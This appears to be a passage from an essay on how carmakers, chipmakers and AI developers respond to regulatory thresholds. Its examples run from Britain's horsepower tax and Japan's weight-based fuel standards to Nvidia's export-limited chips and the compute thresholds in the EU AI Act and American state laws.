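Critics mainly blamed the tax for Britain's weak exports of large cars. The Auckland Star's *Motor Car Tax* (1945) reported from New Zealand that the formula had left Britain with excellent small engines that did not suit some overseas markets. Members of parliament made the same case in 1947. Makers needed to sell many large cars at home to bring down the cost of each one, and the tax kept that market small.

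The export figures support only part of this. From 1934 to 1938 Britain exported 18.5 percent of the cars it made, against 5.9 percent for the United States, though the United States exported nearly three times as many cars. Britain's share of the Australian market rose from 28 to 41.5 percent between 1934 and 1939. About four-fifths of its exports went to the Empire, where some countries charged lower duties on British goods. The tax also kept large American cars out of Britain, which gave British makers a protected market in which to build small cars cheaply. When the government cut the rate by a quarter in 1935, partly to help exports, sales of powerful cars abroad did not grow as it had hoped. Bennett himself pointed to a bigger obstacle, which was that American makers produced over four million cars a year, ten times the British total, and could spread the cost of their tools over far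 more cars.

The government first repaired the tax by counting the stroke as well as the bore. From January 1947 it taxed new cars on displacement, at £1 per 100 cc, so the owner of either two-litre engine described above would pay £20 a year. Under the old formula, at 25 shillings per horsepower, the owner would have paid £17.50 for the narrow engine and £23.75 for the square one. The change removed the tax advantage of narrow cylinders, but the tax still penalised large engines. Christopher Shawcross, who opened the June 1947 debate, complained that the tax on larger cars was now higher than before.

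Makers had asked for this tax, but soon turned against it. In December 1946, before the tax began, a member of parliament said that they now wanted to scrap it (Hansard, 1946). Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, replied that he could not keep up with their changing views. In April 1947 he noted that the tax was less than four months old and that many makers were asking for a flat fee and a higher petrol tax instead (Hansard, 1947). He gave way in June, announcing that the tax on every new car would be £10 a year from January 1948. He said the capacity tax had been only a "judicial separation" of design from taxation.

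That had been the annual tax on an eight-horsepower car. A Rolls-Royce Silver Wraith first registered in 1948 was taxed the same each year as a 918 cc Morris Minor. Dalton shifted the tax on luxury to the purchase price by doubling purchase tax to 66⅔ percent on cars that cost £1,000 or more before tax. Price is a closer measure of luxury than piston area, but the £1,000 threshold created a new notch. The year after the increase, Jaguar launched its XK120 sports car at a basic price just under £1,000.

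To protect revenue, Dalton left older cars on the horsepower tax. The owner of an old ten-horsepower car therefore paid £12.50, while the owner of a new car with twice the rating paid £10. A member of parliament raised this anomaly two years later (Hansard, 1949).

British engines changed shape over the following decade. *Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, a review for American engineers, noted a move towards cylinders about as wide as their stroke, and sometimes wider. Ford's 1959 Anglia had a bore of 81 mm and a stroke of only 48 mm. Buyers also chose larger engines. Clausager reports that 7.5 percent of new cars sold in Britain in 1955 had engines above 2,500 cc, compared with 0.5 percent in Germany and 0.2 percent in France, where a steep annual tax began at about three litres. Britain could give up its proxy because it mostly wanted revenue, which a flat fee and a tax on price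 could supply.

### Multipliers for turbochargers and rotary engines

Racing authorities could not give up so easily, because they have to put cars of similar speed in the same class, so they used equivalence factors. From 1966 Formula One allowed three litres without a compressor or 1.5 litres with one, a factor of 2. No team thought the smaller engine worth racing until Renault in 1977. By 1986 the best turbocharged engines produced more than 1,000 horsepower in qualifying, against about 500 from the usual three-litre engine of a few years before, or four times as much power per litre. The factor of 2 had been too harsh on the smaller engine at first and was later far too lenient. Officials limited the fuel for each race, then the boost pressure, and banned turbochargers from 1989. When turbochargers returned in 2014, the rules also limited the rate at which fuel could flow to the engine.

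In rallying and sports-car racing, the factor was 1.4 for many years. Larger classes generally had to carry more weight, so makers chose engine sizes that fell just below a class limit when multiplied by the factor.

| Car | Displacement | Displacement × 1.4 | Class limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche 935/2.0 | 1,425 cc | 1,995 cc | 2,000 cc |
| Peugeot 205 Turbo 16 | 1,775 cc | 2,485 cc | 2,500 cc |
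| Audi Sport Quattro | 2,133 cc | 2,986 cc | 3,000 cc |
| Ferrari GTO (1984) | 2,855 cc | 3,997 cc | 4,000 cc |

Audi's earlier Quattro had a 2,144 cc engine, which counted as 3,002 cc after multiplication. For the Sport Quattro, Audi made the cylinders a fraction of a millimetre narrower and got under the limit. The Ferrari GTO's engine is an odd size because of the same table.

Ferrari's road cars show how quickly such a factor goes out of date. The first turbocharger multiplied the two-litre V8's peak mean effective pressure by 1.41, so a factor of 1.4 would have been almost exactly right. A later version with an intercooler reached 1.93 times the pressure of the engine without a turbocharger. Officials raised the racing factor to 1.7 in the late 1980s, and makers chose engine sizes to suit. Nissan gave its 1989 Skyline GT-R a 2,568 cc engine, which counted as 4,366 cc in a class with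 a limit of 4,500 cc.

A multiplier works better where the advantage is fixed by the engine's geometry. A rotary, or Wankel, engine has three-sided rotors instead of pistons, and its official displacement counts the volume of one working chamber per rotor. The Mazda RX-8 has two rotors, each counted as 654 cc, for an official displacement of 1,308 cc. Each rotor fires once per turn of the output shaft, while a four-stroke cylinder fires once every two turns, so over two turns the RX-8 engine takes in as much air as a 2,616 cc four-stroke piston engine.

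Ireland, which taxed cars by displacement, multiplied the figure for rotary engines by 1.5, so the RX-8 was taxed as a 1,962 cc car. A factor based on air intake alone would have been 2, so the rotary engine kept part of its advantage. But the factor did not need regular revision, because a rotor fires once per turn of the output shaft however much the engine improves. By contrast, a turbocharger's advantage depends on its boost, which engineers can keep raising.

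### Japan's small cars and the 64-horsepower ceiling

In 1949, Japan created a class of very small cars, called *kei* ("light") cars, and gave their owners lower taxes and other privileges. The class has limits on both body size and displacement. The displacement limit for a four-stroke engine began at 150 cc and rose to 360 cc in 1951, 550 cc in 1976 and 660 cc in 1990.

Until 1955, the early kei car rules limited two-stroke engines to two-thirds of the displacement allowed for four-strokes. This was equivalent to multiplying a two-stroke's displacement by 1.5, because it fires on every revolution. The government then allowed 360 cc for both types. The first successful kei cars, from Suzuki and Subaru, had two-stroke engines, and by 1970 Daihatsu was getting 40 horsepower from one. Tighter emission standards in the 1970s made it hard to keep using two-strokes. Makers argued that they could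 not build a usable 360 cc engine that met the standards, and the government raised the limit to 550 cc.

In the 1980s makers turned to compressors. In 1989 Subaru sold a 547 cc engine with or without a supercharger, which compresses air like a turbocharger but takes its power from the engine's shaft rather than the exhaust.

| Subaru 547 cc engine | Power | Engine speed at peak power | Mean effective pressure |
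|---|---|---|---|
| Without supercharger | 38 hp | 7,500 rpm | 8.2 bar |
| With supercharger | 61 hp | 6,400 rpm | 15.4 bar |

Power rose by 61 percent even though the supercharged engine turned more slowly. Subaru also lowered the compression ratio from 10 to 8.5, which reduces efficiency. Suzuki had achieved slightly more power in 1987 with the turbocharged Alto Works. According to AutoSpeed (2004), it was the first kei car to reach 64 PS (metric horsepower).

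From 1990 that figure, the output of the most powerful kei car then on sale, became the ceiling for the whole class. The makers agreed to it among themselves because they feared that a power race would make the class look undeserving of its tax privileges. AutoSpeed describes the ceiling as a limit that the Japanese government enforced, and Curbside Classic's *1990 Suzuki Alto CN21 Works RS/X* calls it legal. But it had no legal force, since Japanese authorities accepted the British-built Caterham Seven 160 as a kei car with 80 PS.

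The ceiling stopped the race in advertised power. Curbside Classic notes, with some suspicion, that the Alto's rating stayed at 64 PS when its engine grew from 547 to 657 cc in 1990. But engineers could still raise torque at lower engine speeds. Subaru built two supercharged 658 cc engines rated at 64 PS, one with up to 89 newton-metres of torque and the other with up to 106. The second figure implies a peak mean effective pressure of 20.2 bar, close to that of Ferrari's last turbocharged two-litre car.

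Makers also took advantage of other parts of the rules. Suzuki intended the basic Alto for private buyers but sold it as a commercial vehicle from 1979, so buyers avoided a 15.5 percent excise tax. Competitors followed within a year or so, and "commercial" versions almost replaced ordinary kei passenger cars until Japan abolished the excise tax in 1989.

### China's tax by the litre

China charges a consumption tax on new cars according to displacement. The present rates date from September 2008.

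| Displacement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.0 litre | 1% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 litres | 3% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 litres | 5% |
| 2.0 to 2.5 litres | 9% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 litres | 12% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 litres | 25% |
| Above 4.0 litres | 40% |

The rate applies to a price that already includes the tax, so a maker that wants to keep 100 yuan must charge 100 / (1 − rate), which is 114 yuan at 12 percent and 133 at 25 percent. Crossing the three-litre line therefore adds about 17 percent to the price, about as much as Italy's two-litre line did. Crossing the 1.5-litre line adds only about 2 percent.

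Mercedes-Benz has offered the S-Class in China with a 2.5-litre version of a six-cylinder engine that has three litres in Europe. The smaller version falls into the 9 percent tax band instead of the 12 percent one, which suggests a tax effect. Small turbocharged engines also sell widely in China, including the 204-horsepower, 1.5-litre engine in the Mercedes C-Class. That engine is weak evidence of a tax effect, because Mercedes sells a similar one in Europe and the tax saving at 1.5 litres is small.

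The government has also used displacement for temporary tax cuts. From October 2015 to the end of 2016, it halved the 10 percent purchase tax on cars of up to 1.6 litres, whether or not they had a turbocharger. When it repeated the measure in 2022, it raised the limit to two litres but excluded cars that cost more than 300,000 yuan.

China had already added a price-based charge to its consumption tax. In December 2016 it began charging buyers a further 10 percent on cars priced at 1.3 million yuan or more before VAT. In July 2025 the government lowered the threshold to 900,000 yuan and made clear that the charge covered electric cars. Electric cars have no engine displacement, so a tax based on displacement could not cover them, even with a multiplier.

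### Carbon dioxide and the laboratory test

For new cars registered from 1 July 2008, Ireland replaced displacement with grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre as its tax measure. By 2014 the annual tax ran from €120 for a car with no emissions to €2,350 for one above 225 grams. If the aim is to tax a car's effect on the climate, emissions are a much closer measure than displacement. A turbocharger, a rotary engine or a heavy body changes how much fuel the car burns, and therefore its emissions, so the tax doesn't need a multiplier to account for them.

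Buyers responded by switching to diesel, which usually emits less carbon dioxide per kilometre. Diesels rose from less than 30 percent of new cars in 2007 to about 70 percent by 2011. But diesels of that period emitted more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and were not taxed. In 2020 Ireland supplemented the carbon dioxide tax with a charge for nitrogen oxides when a car is first registered.

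The carbon dioxide figure also came from a laboratory test. Technicians put the car on rollers and drove it through a set pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, averaging only 34 kilometres per hour. A maker could lower the result without saving the customer any fuel, by preparing the test car with hard tyres, a fully charged battery and as little equipment as the rules allowed.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, has compared official figures with drivers' own fuel records from several European countries. Cars emitted about 8 percent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39 percent more in 2017. Over the same years, the average official figure for new cars in the EU fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or by 30 percent. Adjusted for the gap, the average fell from about 184 to 165 grams, or by 10 percent, so roughly two-thirds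 of the official improvement in grams did not occur on the road.

Some gap is normal, because people drive faster than the test and use air conditioning. The gap's growth is evidence of gaming, because driving habits changed much less over the same 16 years. The growth coincided with carbon dioxide taxes in many countries and with EU limits on the average emissions of each maker's cars. Some of the growth came from engines and hybrid systems that did save fuel in gentle driving but saved less on a motorway.

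Most of this was redesign or careful use of loose test rules, but Volkswagen's conduct amounts to a false declaration. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in its diesels detected when a car was being tested and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. Rallying had a similar case. Officials had limited the air reaching a turbocharger with a narrow ring, called a restrictor, because air supply tracks power more closely than displacement does. In 1995 they found that Toyota's restrictor could shift to let extra air past, and banned the team for a year.

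The EU introduced a longer and faster laboratory test from 2017, and from 2021 required new cars to carry meters that record their fuel use on the road. The European Commission published the first results in 2024. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 percent more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on petrol, emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because owners charged them less often than the test rules assumed. The meters are the closest measure of real emissions so far, but EU regulators have used them to check the test rather than to set each owner's tax.

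### Smaller engines without an engine tax

From about 2005, makers around the world replaced large engines with small turbocharged ones, a practice known as downsizing. Volkswagen launched a 170-horsepower 1.4-litre engine that used 5 percent less fuel than its earlier two-litre engine. BMW replaced three-litre six-cylinder engines with two-litre four-cylinder ones, and in 2012 Ford replaced a 1.6-litre engine with a one-litre engine of equal power. These engines resemble those in Italian cars of the 1980s, but displacement taxes were not the main cause of downsizing.

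Fuel-economy and emission rules were more important. The EU required new cars to average 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2015 and later 95, with heavy fines for makers that missed their targets. A petrol engine wastes energy when it runs far below full power, because the throttle is nearly closed and the pistons must work to pull air past it. A smaller engine helps because it runs with the throttle further open and has less friction, and a turbocharger supplies extra power when the driver needs it. In the United States, which has no national displacement tax, Ford sold turbocharged V6 pickup trucks alongside its V8s from 2011.

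A displacement tax leaves different evidence from an emissions rule. The tax gives makers a reason to build engines just below a particular size, and to design one specially for the country that has the tax, as Ferrari did for Italy. An emissions rule rewards any fuel saving, whatever the engine's size, and a maker can use the same engine in every market.

Makers sometimes have both fuel economy and tax reasons to shrink an engine. Ferrari returned to turbochargers in 2014 with the California T, whose 3,855 cc engine replaced the previous model's 4,297 cc one. The change reduced fuel consumption and, in China, moved the car from the 40 percent tax band to the 25 percent band.

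## When does it pay to redesign around a threshold?

Ferrari shrank an engine to 1,991 cc for Italy, but it also sold cars there with much larger engines, on which buyers paid the luxury rate. A small model shows why both choices made sense.

Let q be the output that buyers want, such as power. A maker produces q with a measured input x, such as displacement, and an unmeasured input z, such as air pressure in the cylinders. One combination of the two is cheapest, and x* is the amount of the measured input in it. A law then imposes a cost F on every product whose x is above a threshold T. If x* is below T, the maker carries on as before. If x* is above T, the maker can keep the cheapest design and bear F, or cut x to T and add enough z to get q back. Redesign pays when

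(cost of q with x at T) − (cost of q with x at x*) < F

Cutting x further below T costs more and saves nothing, so redesigned products should cluster at T or just under it. Where extra z cannot fully restore q, the left side also includes what buyers would have paid for the lost output, which was a third of the power in the case of Ferrari's first two-litre car.

Near the cheapest design, a small change costs very little, because the maker has already adjusted both inputs until no swap between them saves money. The extra cost grows roughly with the square of the distance moved:

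extra cost ≈ ½ × k × (x* − T)²

The constant k measures how quickly costs rise as a design moves away from the cheapest one. The greatest distance worth moving is √(2F/k), where the extra cost equals F. Makers bring products that start within this distance above T down to T, and leave products further above unchanged and pay F. Doubling F or halving k increases the distance by about 41 percent.

k is small when x has a close substitute. k also falls over time. Just after a law takes effect, engineers can only adjust an existing product, but when they next design one from scratch, they can choose every part with the threshold in mind. Substitutes can also improve, as turbochargers did between the mid-1970s and 1982.

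### A turbocharger against 20 points of VAT

The squared formula suits gradual changes, such as a slightly narrower cylinder. A turbocharger is a single large expense, so it is easier to compare its cost with F directly. After 1982, Italy charged 18 percent VAT on cars up to two litres and 38 percent on larger ones. Assume that a turbocharged two-litre engine costs 1.5 million lire more to build than a larger engine of equal power. The buyer pays VAT on the turbocharger too, but at the lower rate. All amounts in the table are in millions of lire.

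| Price before tax with the larger engine | Buyer pays for the larger engine | Buyer pays for the turbocharged two-litre | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.0 | 11.2 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 55.2 | 49.0 | 6.2 |

For the middle car, F is 20 percent of 20 million, or 4 million lire. The turbocharger costs 1.77 million with VAT, which leaves a saving of about 2.2 million. On these assumptions, the redesign pays for any car that costs more than about 8.9 million lire before tax. Because F rises with the car's price and the turbocharger's cost does not, a percentage tax gives the makers of expensive cars the strongest reason to redesign.

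The maker must also pay to develop the engine, say 5 billion lire. If it raises its price to capture the whole saving, it gains about 1.9 million lire before VAT on each 20-million-lire car and recovers the development cost after about 2,650 cars. At 40 million lire per car, it needs only about 950. The maker can recover this one-time cost because F recurs on every car sold. AI compute thresholds attach duties to a model or its developer, so those duties do not grow with each sale in the same way.

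### Notches and smooth taxes

Italy's tax had a notch at two litres, where the buyer's bill jumped. A tax can instead charge the same amount for each extra cubic centimetre. The maker then reduces x until removing one more unit would cost as much as the tax on it. If the tax is t per unit, the maker reduces x by t/k, whatever the engine's original size.

Suppose k is 8 lire per cc squared, so that shrinking an engine by 500 cc while keeping its power costs 1 million lire. If a notch has an F of 4 million lire, it then pays to shrink an engine to the threshold from up to 1,000 cc above it. The table compares this notch with a smooth tax of 2,000 lire per cc.

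| Cheapest engine size | Size chosen with a notch at 2,000 cc | Size chosen with a smooth tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 cc | 1,900 cc | 1,650 cc |
| 2,200 cc | 2,000 cc | 1,950 cc |
| 2,900 cc | 2,000 cc | 2,650 cc |
| 3,500 cc | 3,500 cc | 3,250 cc |

The smooth tax shrinks every engine a little and leaves them in the same order, so displacement still shows which is the most powerful. The notch has no effect on the smallest and largest engines, but it gives the two in the middle the same official size, though one is much more powerful. A notch therefore reduces the proxy's reliability most near the threshold, where the law uses it to tell products apart.

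A smooth tax is harder to study because it leaves no cluster of products at any one size. Economists use the term "kink" for a case between a smooth tax and a notch. Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the choices open to someone changes, from notches, where their level jumps. A tax of 2,000 lire on each cc above 2,000 would create a kink. A 2,001 cc engine would then cost its owner only 2,000 lire more in tax than a 2,000 cc engine, so fewer makers would redesign to avoid it than under a notch.

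### How economists measure bunching

If makers redesign around a notch, unusually many products should appear just on its favourable side. To measure this bunching, researchers sort products into narrow bands by the measured quantity, count the products in each band, and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the notch. The curve estimates the counterfactual distribution, which is how products would be spread without the notch. The bunching is the number of products at the notch minus the curve's estimate.

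The extra products at the notch would otherwise have been elsewhere on the scale, where the counts are therefore too low. Researchers correct for this by raising that part of the curve until the whole curve contains as many products as the real distribution.

Products can cluster just below a threshold even when makers haven't redesigned them to avoid it. Makers have sold engines of just under 2,000 cc in many countries that have no tax notch at two litres. They like to advertise round numbers, and some racing classes have a 2,000 cc limit. Counting every engine just under two litres would therefore exaggerate the effect of Italy's tax. False declarations can also create a cluster without any redesign.

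Real redesign can also be hard to see. A maker that cannot control the measured quantity exactly, or that wants a safety margin, will aim some way below the threshold, so its products will blend into the rest of the distribution. If only a few products exist, a cluster of three or four may be due to chance. The two-litre engines of Ferrari, Lamborghini and Maserati are convincing evidence, even though there are only three, because each company already made a larger version.

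A stronger test is whether the cluster moves when the government moves the notch. If a preference for round numbers caused the cluster, it would stay where it was. Researchers can also compare markets with and without the notch, or look for a shortage of products on the notch's unfavourable side.

Even a clear cluster shows little about how far makers moved. A hundred extra engines at 1,999 cc might replace engines of 2,050 cc, a trivial change, or engines spread between two and three litres. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that researchers cannot infer how strongly people respond to an income tax from the amount of bunching at a kink or notch unless they make assumptions about how incomes would otherwise have been distributed. The same difficulty applies to engines, because nobody can observe the engine a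 maker would have built without the tax.

### American fuel-economy ratings

The United States charges a Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax is $1,000 just below that line and rises in steps of about one mile per gallon to $7,700 for a car rated below 12.5. Each new car must also carry a fuel-economy label that shows its rating rounded to a whole number, so 24.5 becomes 25 and 24.4 becomes 24.

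If makers ignored these cut-offs, about as many cars would fall just below each one as just above it. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that makers finely adjusted their ratings so that cars just qualified for the better treatment. They did this at both the tax cut-offs and the label cut-offs. Missing a label cut-off adds no tax, but it makes the car look worse to buyers. F can therefore be lost sales as well as a payment to the government.

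Fuel economy is much closer than displacement to what the tax targets, but the notches still distort design. Over 150,000 miles, a car that does 22.4 miles per gallon burns about 30 gallons more than one that does 22.5. The less efficient car is taxed $1,000 more, which is over $30 for each extra gallon. Between 22.5 and 23.5 miles per gallon, the tax gives the maker no reason to save fuel. Engineers therefore have good reason to work on the cars closest to a cut-off, even when the same effort would save more fuel on other cars.

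### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy standards gave makers a reason to increase the measured quantity, which was weight. The required fuel economy falls in steps as cars get heavier. Until the rules changed in 2009, the standard was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. A company passes if the average fuel economy of the cars it sells is at least the average of the standards for those cars, so making a car just heavy enough to reach the next step can help it pass.

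Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied every new vehicle on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They counted the versions in each 10 kg weight band and fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the band at each notch. At 1,520 kg they found 285 more versions than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. Across the notches for ordinary cars under the old standard, the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 8.5.

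In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with steps about half as wide. The clusters disappeared from the old threshold weights and formed at the new ones. Fashion, engineering convention and round numbers cannot easily explain that shift, so it is some of the best evidence from any car market that makers redesign around a notch.

Ito and Sallee estimate that makers added weight to about 10 percent of vehicles, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of the vehicle's weight. To calculate that average, they had to assume each car's starting weight, and they cautiously assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step. Some probably moved further, so the true average may be higher.

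The simplest version of the model predicts a gap just below each notch, because the cars there need to add the least weight to reach it. Ito and Sallee saw no obvious gaps. The steps were mostly 250 kg wide, and the average increase at 1,520 kg was 115 kg, so the cars that moved came from across the step. One possible reason is that F differed between companies. A company about to miss its average had much more to gain from a heavier car than one that already met it comfortably.

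The extra weight worked against the purpose of the standards, since heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee used American research on weight and fatal accidents, and a value of $9.3 million for each life, to estimate the harm at about $2,000 for each car that gained weight. If 10 percent of the five million new cars sold in Japan each year had gained weight, the total would be about $1 billion a year. This figure is rough because the 10 percent comes from data that count versions of cars rather than sales, so a model that sold 100,000 counts the same as one that sold 100.

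The government took weight into account because it is harder for a large car than a small one to reach any given fuel economy, so a single standard for all cars would impose very uneven costs. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard did better than a single standard because it evened out some of those costs, although the weight companies added cancelled part of the gain. Letting companies trade credits under a single standard evened out the costs more fully and gave them no reason to add weight.

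### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Nvidia explained how it changed its chips for China, so no statistical test is needed to show that it responded to the export limits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on processing and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. The department now calls the processing figure "total processing performance", which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800.

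The rule did not cover a chip that was under either limit, so Nvidia could reduce whichever specification was cheaper to reduce. Its newer chip, the H100, had about three times the processing performance the limit allowed, and a version slow enough to pass would have lost most of its value. Nvidia instead slowed the connections between chips. It sold the A800 in place of the A100 and the H800 in place of the H100, both with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. Peak processing performance did not change, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

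In the model's terms, F was the loss of a market. Fortune (2023) reports that in August 2022, after an earlier government order, Nvidia disclosed that $400 million of quarterly sales to China were at risk. The redesign cost little because Nvidia only had to restrict part of a chip it already made. Nvidia was offering the A800 within about a month of the October rule, whereas Ferrari sold weak two-litre cars for years before it turbocharged one.

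Slower connections hinder the training of a large AI model because the work is divided among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a chip waiting for data does nothing useful. But programmers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating while the data travel. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In this case the customers made up for part of the lost connection speed with better software, which the threshold did not measure.

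The Commerce Department rewrote the measure a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that officials thought chips like these could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. A senior official said the new rules were aimed at the A800 and H800, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November and removed the limit on transfer speed. It requires a licence for a data-centre chip if total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

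A density limit also stops companies from avoiding the rule by splitting chips. Under a limit on processing alone, a company could split a chip into two halves that each fall below it, and sell twice as many. CSET suggests that officials did not just lower the processing limit because that would also have caught gaming chips and old data-centre chips. Halving a chip leaves its density unchanged because its performance and area fall together. The A100 has a density of 6.04, and Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that the new density limit is only slightly lower, so half an A100 would still need a licence. The rule also adds together all the chips on one circuit board.

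The department also requires sellers of chips slightly below these limits to notify it before exporting to China and wait up to 25 days for an answer. To avoid notification, a chip with half the processing performance of an A100 would need a density below 1.6. That would take nearly four times as much silicon for the same performance, which makes the redesign expensive. Notification also shows officials what makers are building just below the limits. Rhodium Group notes that a chipmaker must therefore consider the risk that officials will tighten the limits after seeing how the industry responds. A maker that expects only a year of sales has less time to recover the cost of a redesign.

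Nvidia still redesigned its chip for China again. The new chip, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Chips in that range required notification only if their performance reached 2,400 or their density reached 3.2. The H20 could move data to and from its memory faster than the H100. The rule did not count this speed, which helps a finished model answer quickly. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well.

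The current rules do count memory bandwidth. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial, if their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a further rule in November covers the use of American chips in data centres abroad and requires licences for sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

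## What do compute thresholds count?

Nvidia could tell from a chip's specifications whether it fell under the export limits, but a developer that faces a compute threshold must first work out which operations count toward the total. A model's abilities may come from its own pre-training, later reinforcement learning, text generated by another model, and years of experiments. Developers can use more of whatever the rules leave out without raising the measured total.

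| Instrument | Figure | Training that counts | Status | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, set in guidelines | Operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters | Duties apply since August 2025 | Not counted |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | All computation meant to improve the model before deployment | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Counted only where it helps to train the model |
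| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run, plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since January 2026 | No duty attached |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Largely as in California | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | No duty attached |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, with no list of stages | Revoked January 2025 | No duty attached |
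| California, SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Training, with a separate figure for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 | No duty attached |

The American thresholds come from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

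Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. It defines a "frontier model" as one above 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law covers only developers that use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, so it normally doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

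New York's RAISE Act was broader when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to amendments that largely replaced its definitions with California's.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so the laws differ greatly in what they cover. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, so they are not frontier models under California's definition.

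The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. A model trained in integer arithmetic could have a very low official compute count in Europe. Developers train large models in floating-point formats today, so nobody yet benefits from this difference.

### What a developer saves by staying below the EU line

The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. Every provider in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, test the model, and protect it against theft and attack.

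The risk duties last as long as the model is in use, so a developer below the threshold avoids ongoing work as well as a set of tests before release.

Companies that release their models openly have more to lose by crossing the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Both exemptions end once the model counts as a systemic risk. In the redesign model, F is therefore larger for these companies than for those that sell access to closed models of the same size.

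Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

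### What counts towards 10²⁵

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. It gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. (Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced.)

The Commission explained how to apply this in its 2025 guidelines. Providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

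| Computation | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Named in the recital |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Named in the recital |
| Reinforcement learning, updates to the model | Counted | Changes the parameters |
| Reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks | Unclear, probably counted | Not named, but contributes to capabilities |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts | Excluded | On the Commission's list of exclusions |
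| Running a reward model | Unclear | Not named |
| Producing private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Counted | Needed to obtain the samples that the developer kept |
| Producing public synthetic data | Excluded | Hard to tell from other public data |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | On the list of exclusions |
| Running a teacher to produce private training data | Counted | Treated as synthetic data |
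| Training models that the developer merges or builds on | Counted | Their parameters become part of the new model |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Excluded | Only people learn from them |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Excluded | Do not improve the model |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | On the list of exclusions |
| Answering users after release | Excluded | Takes place after deployment |

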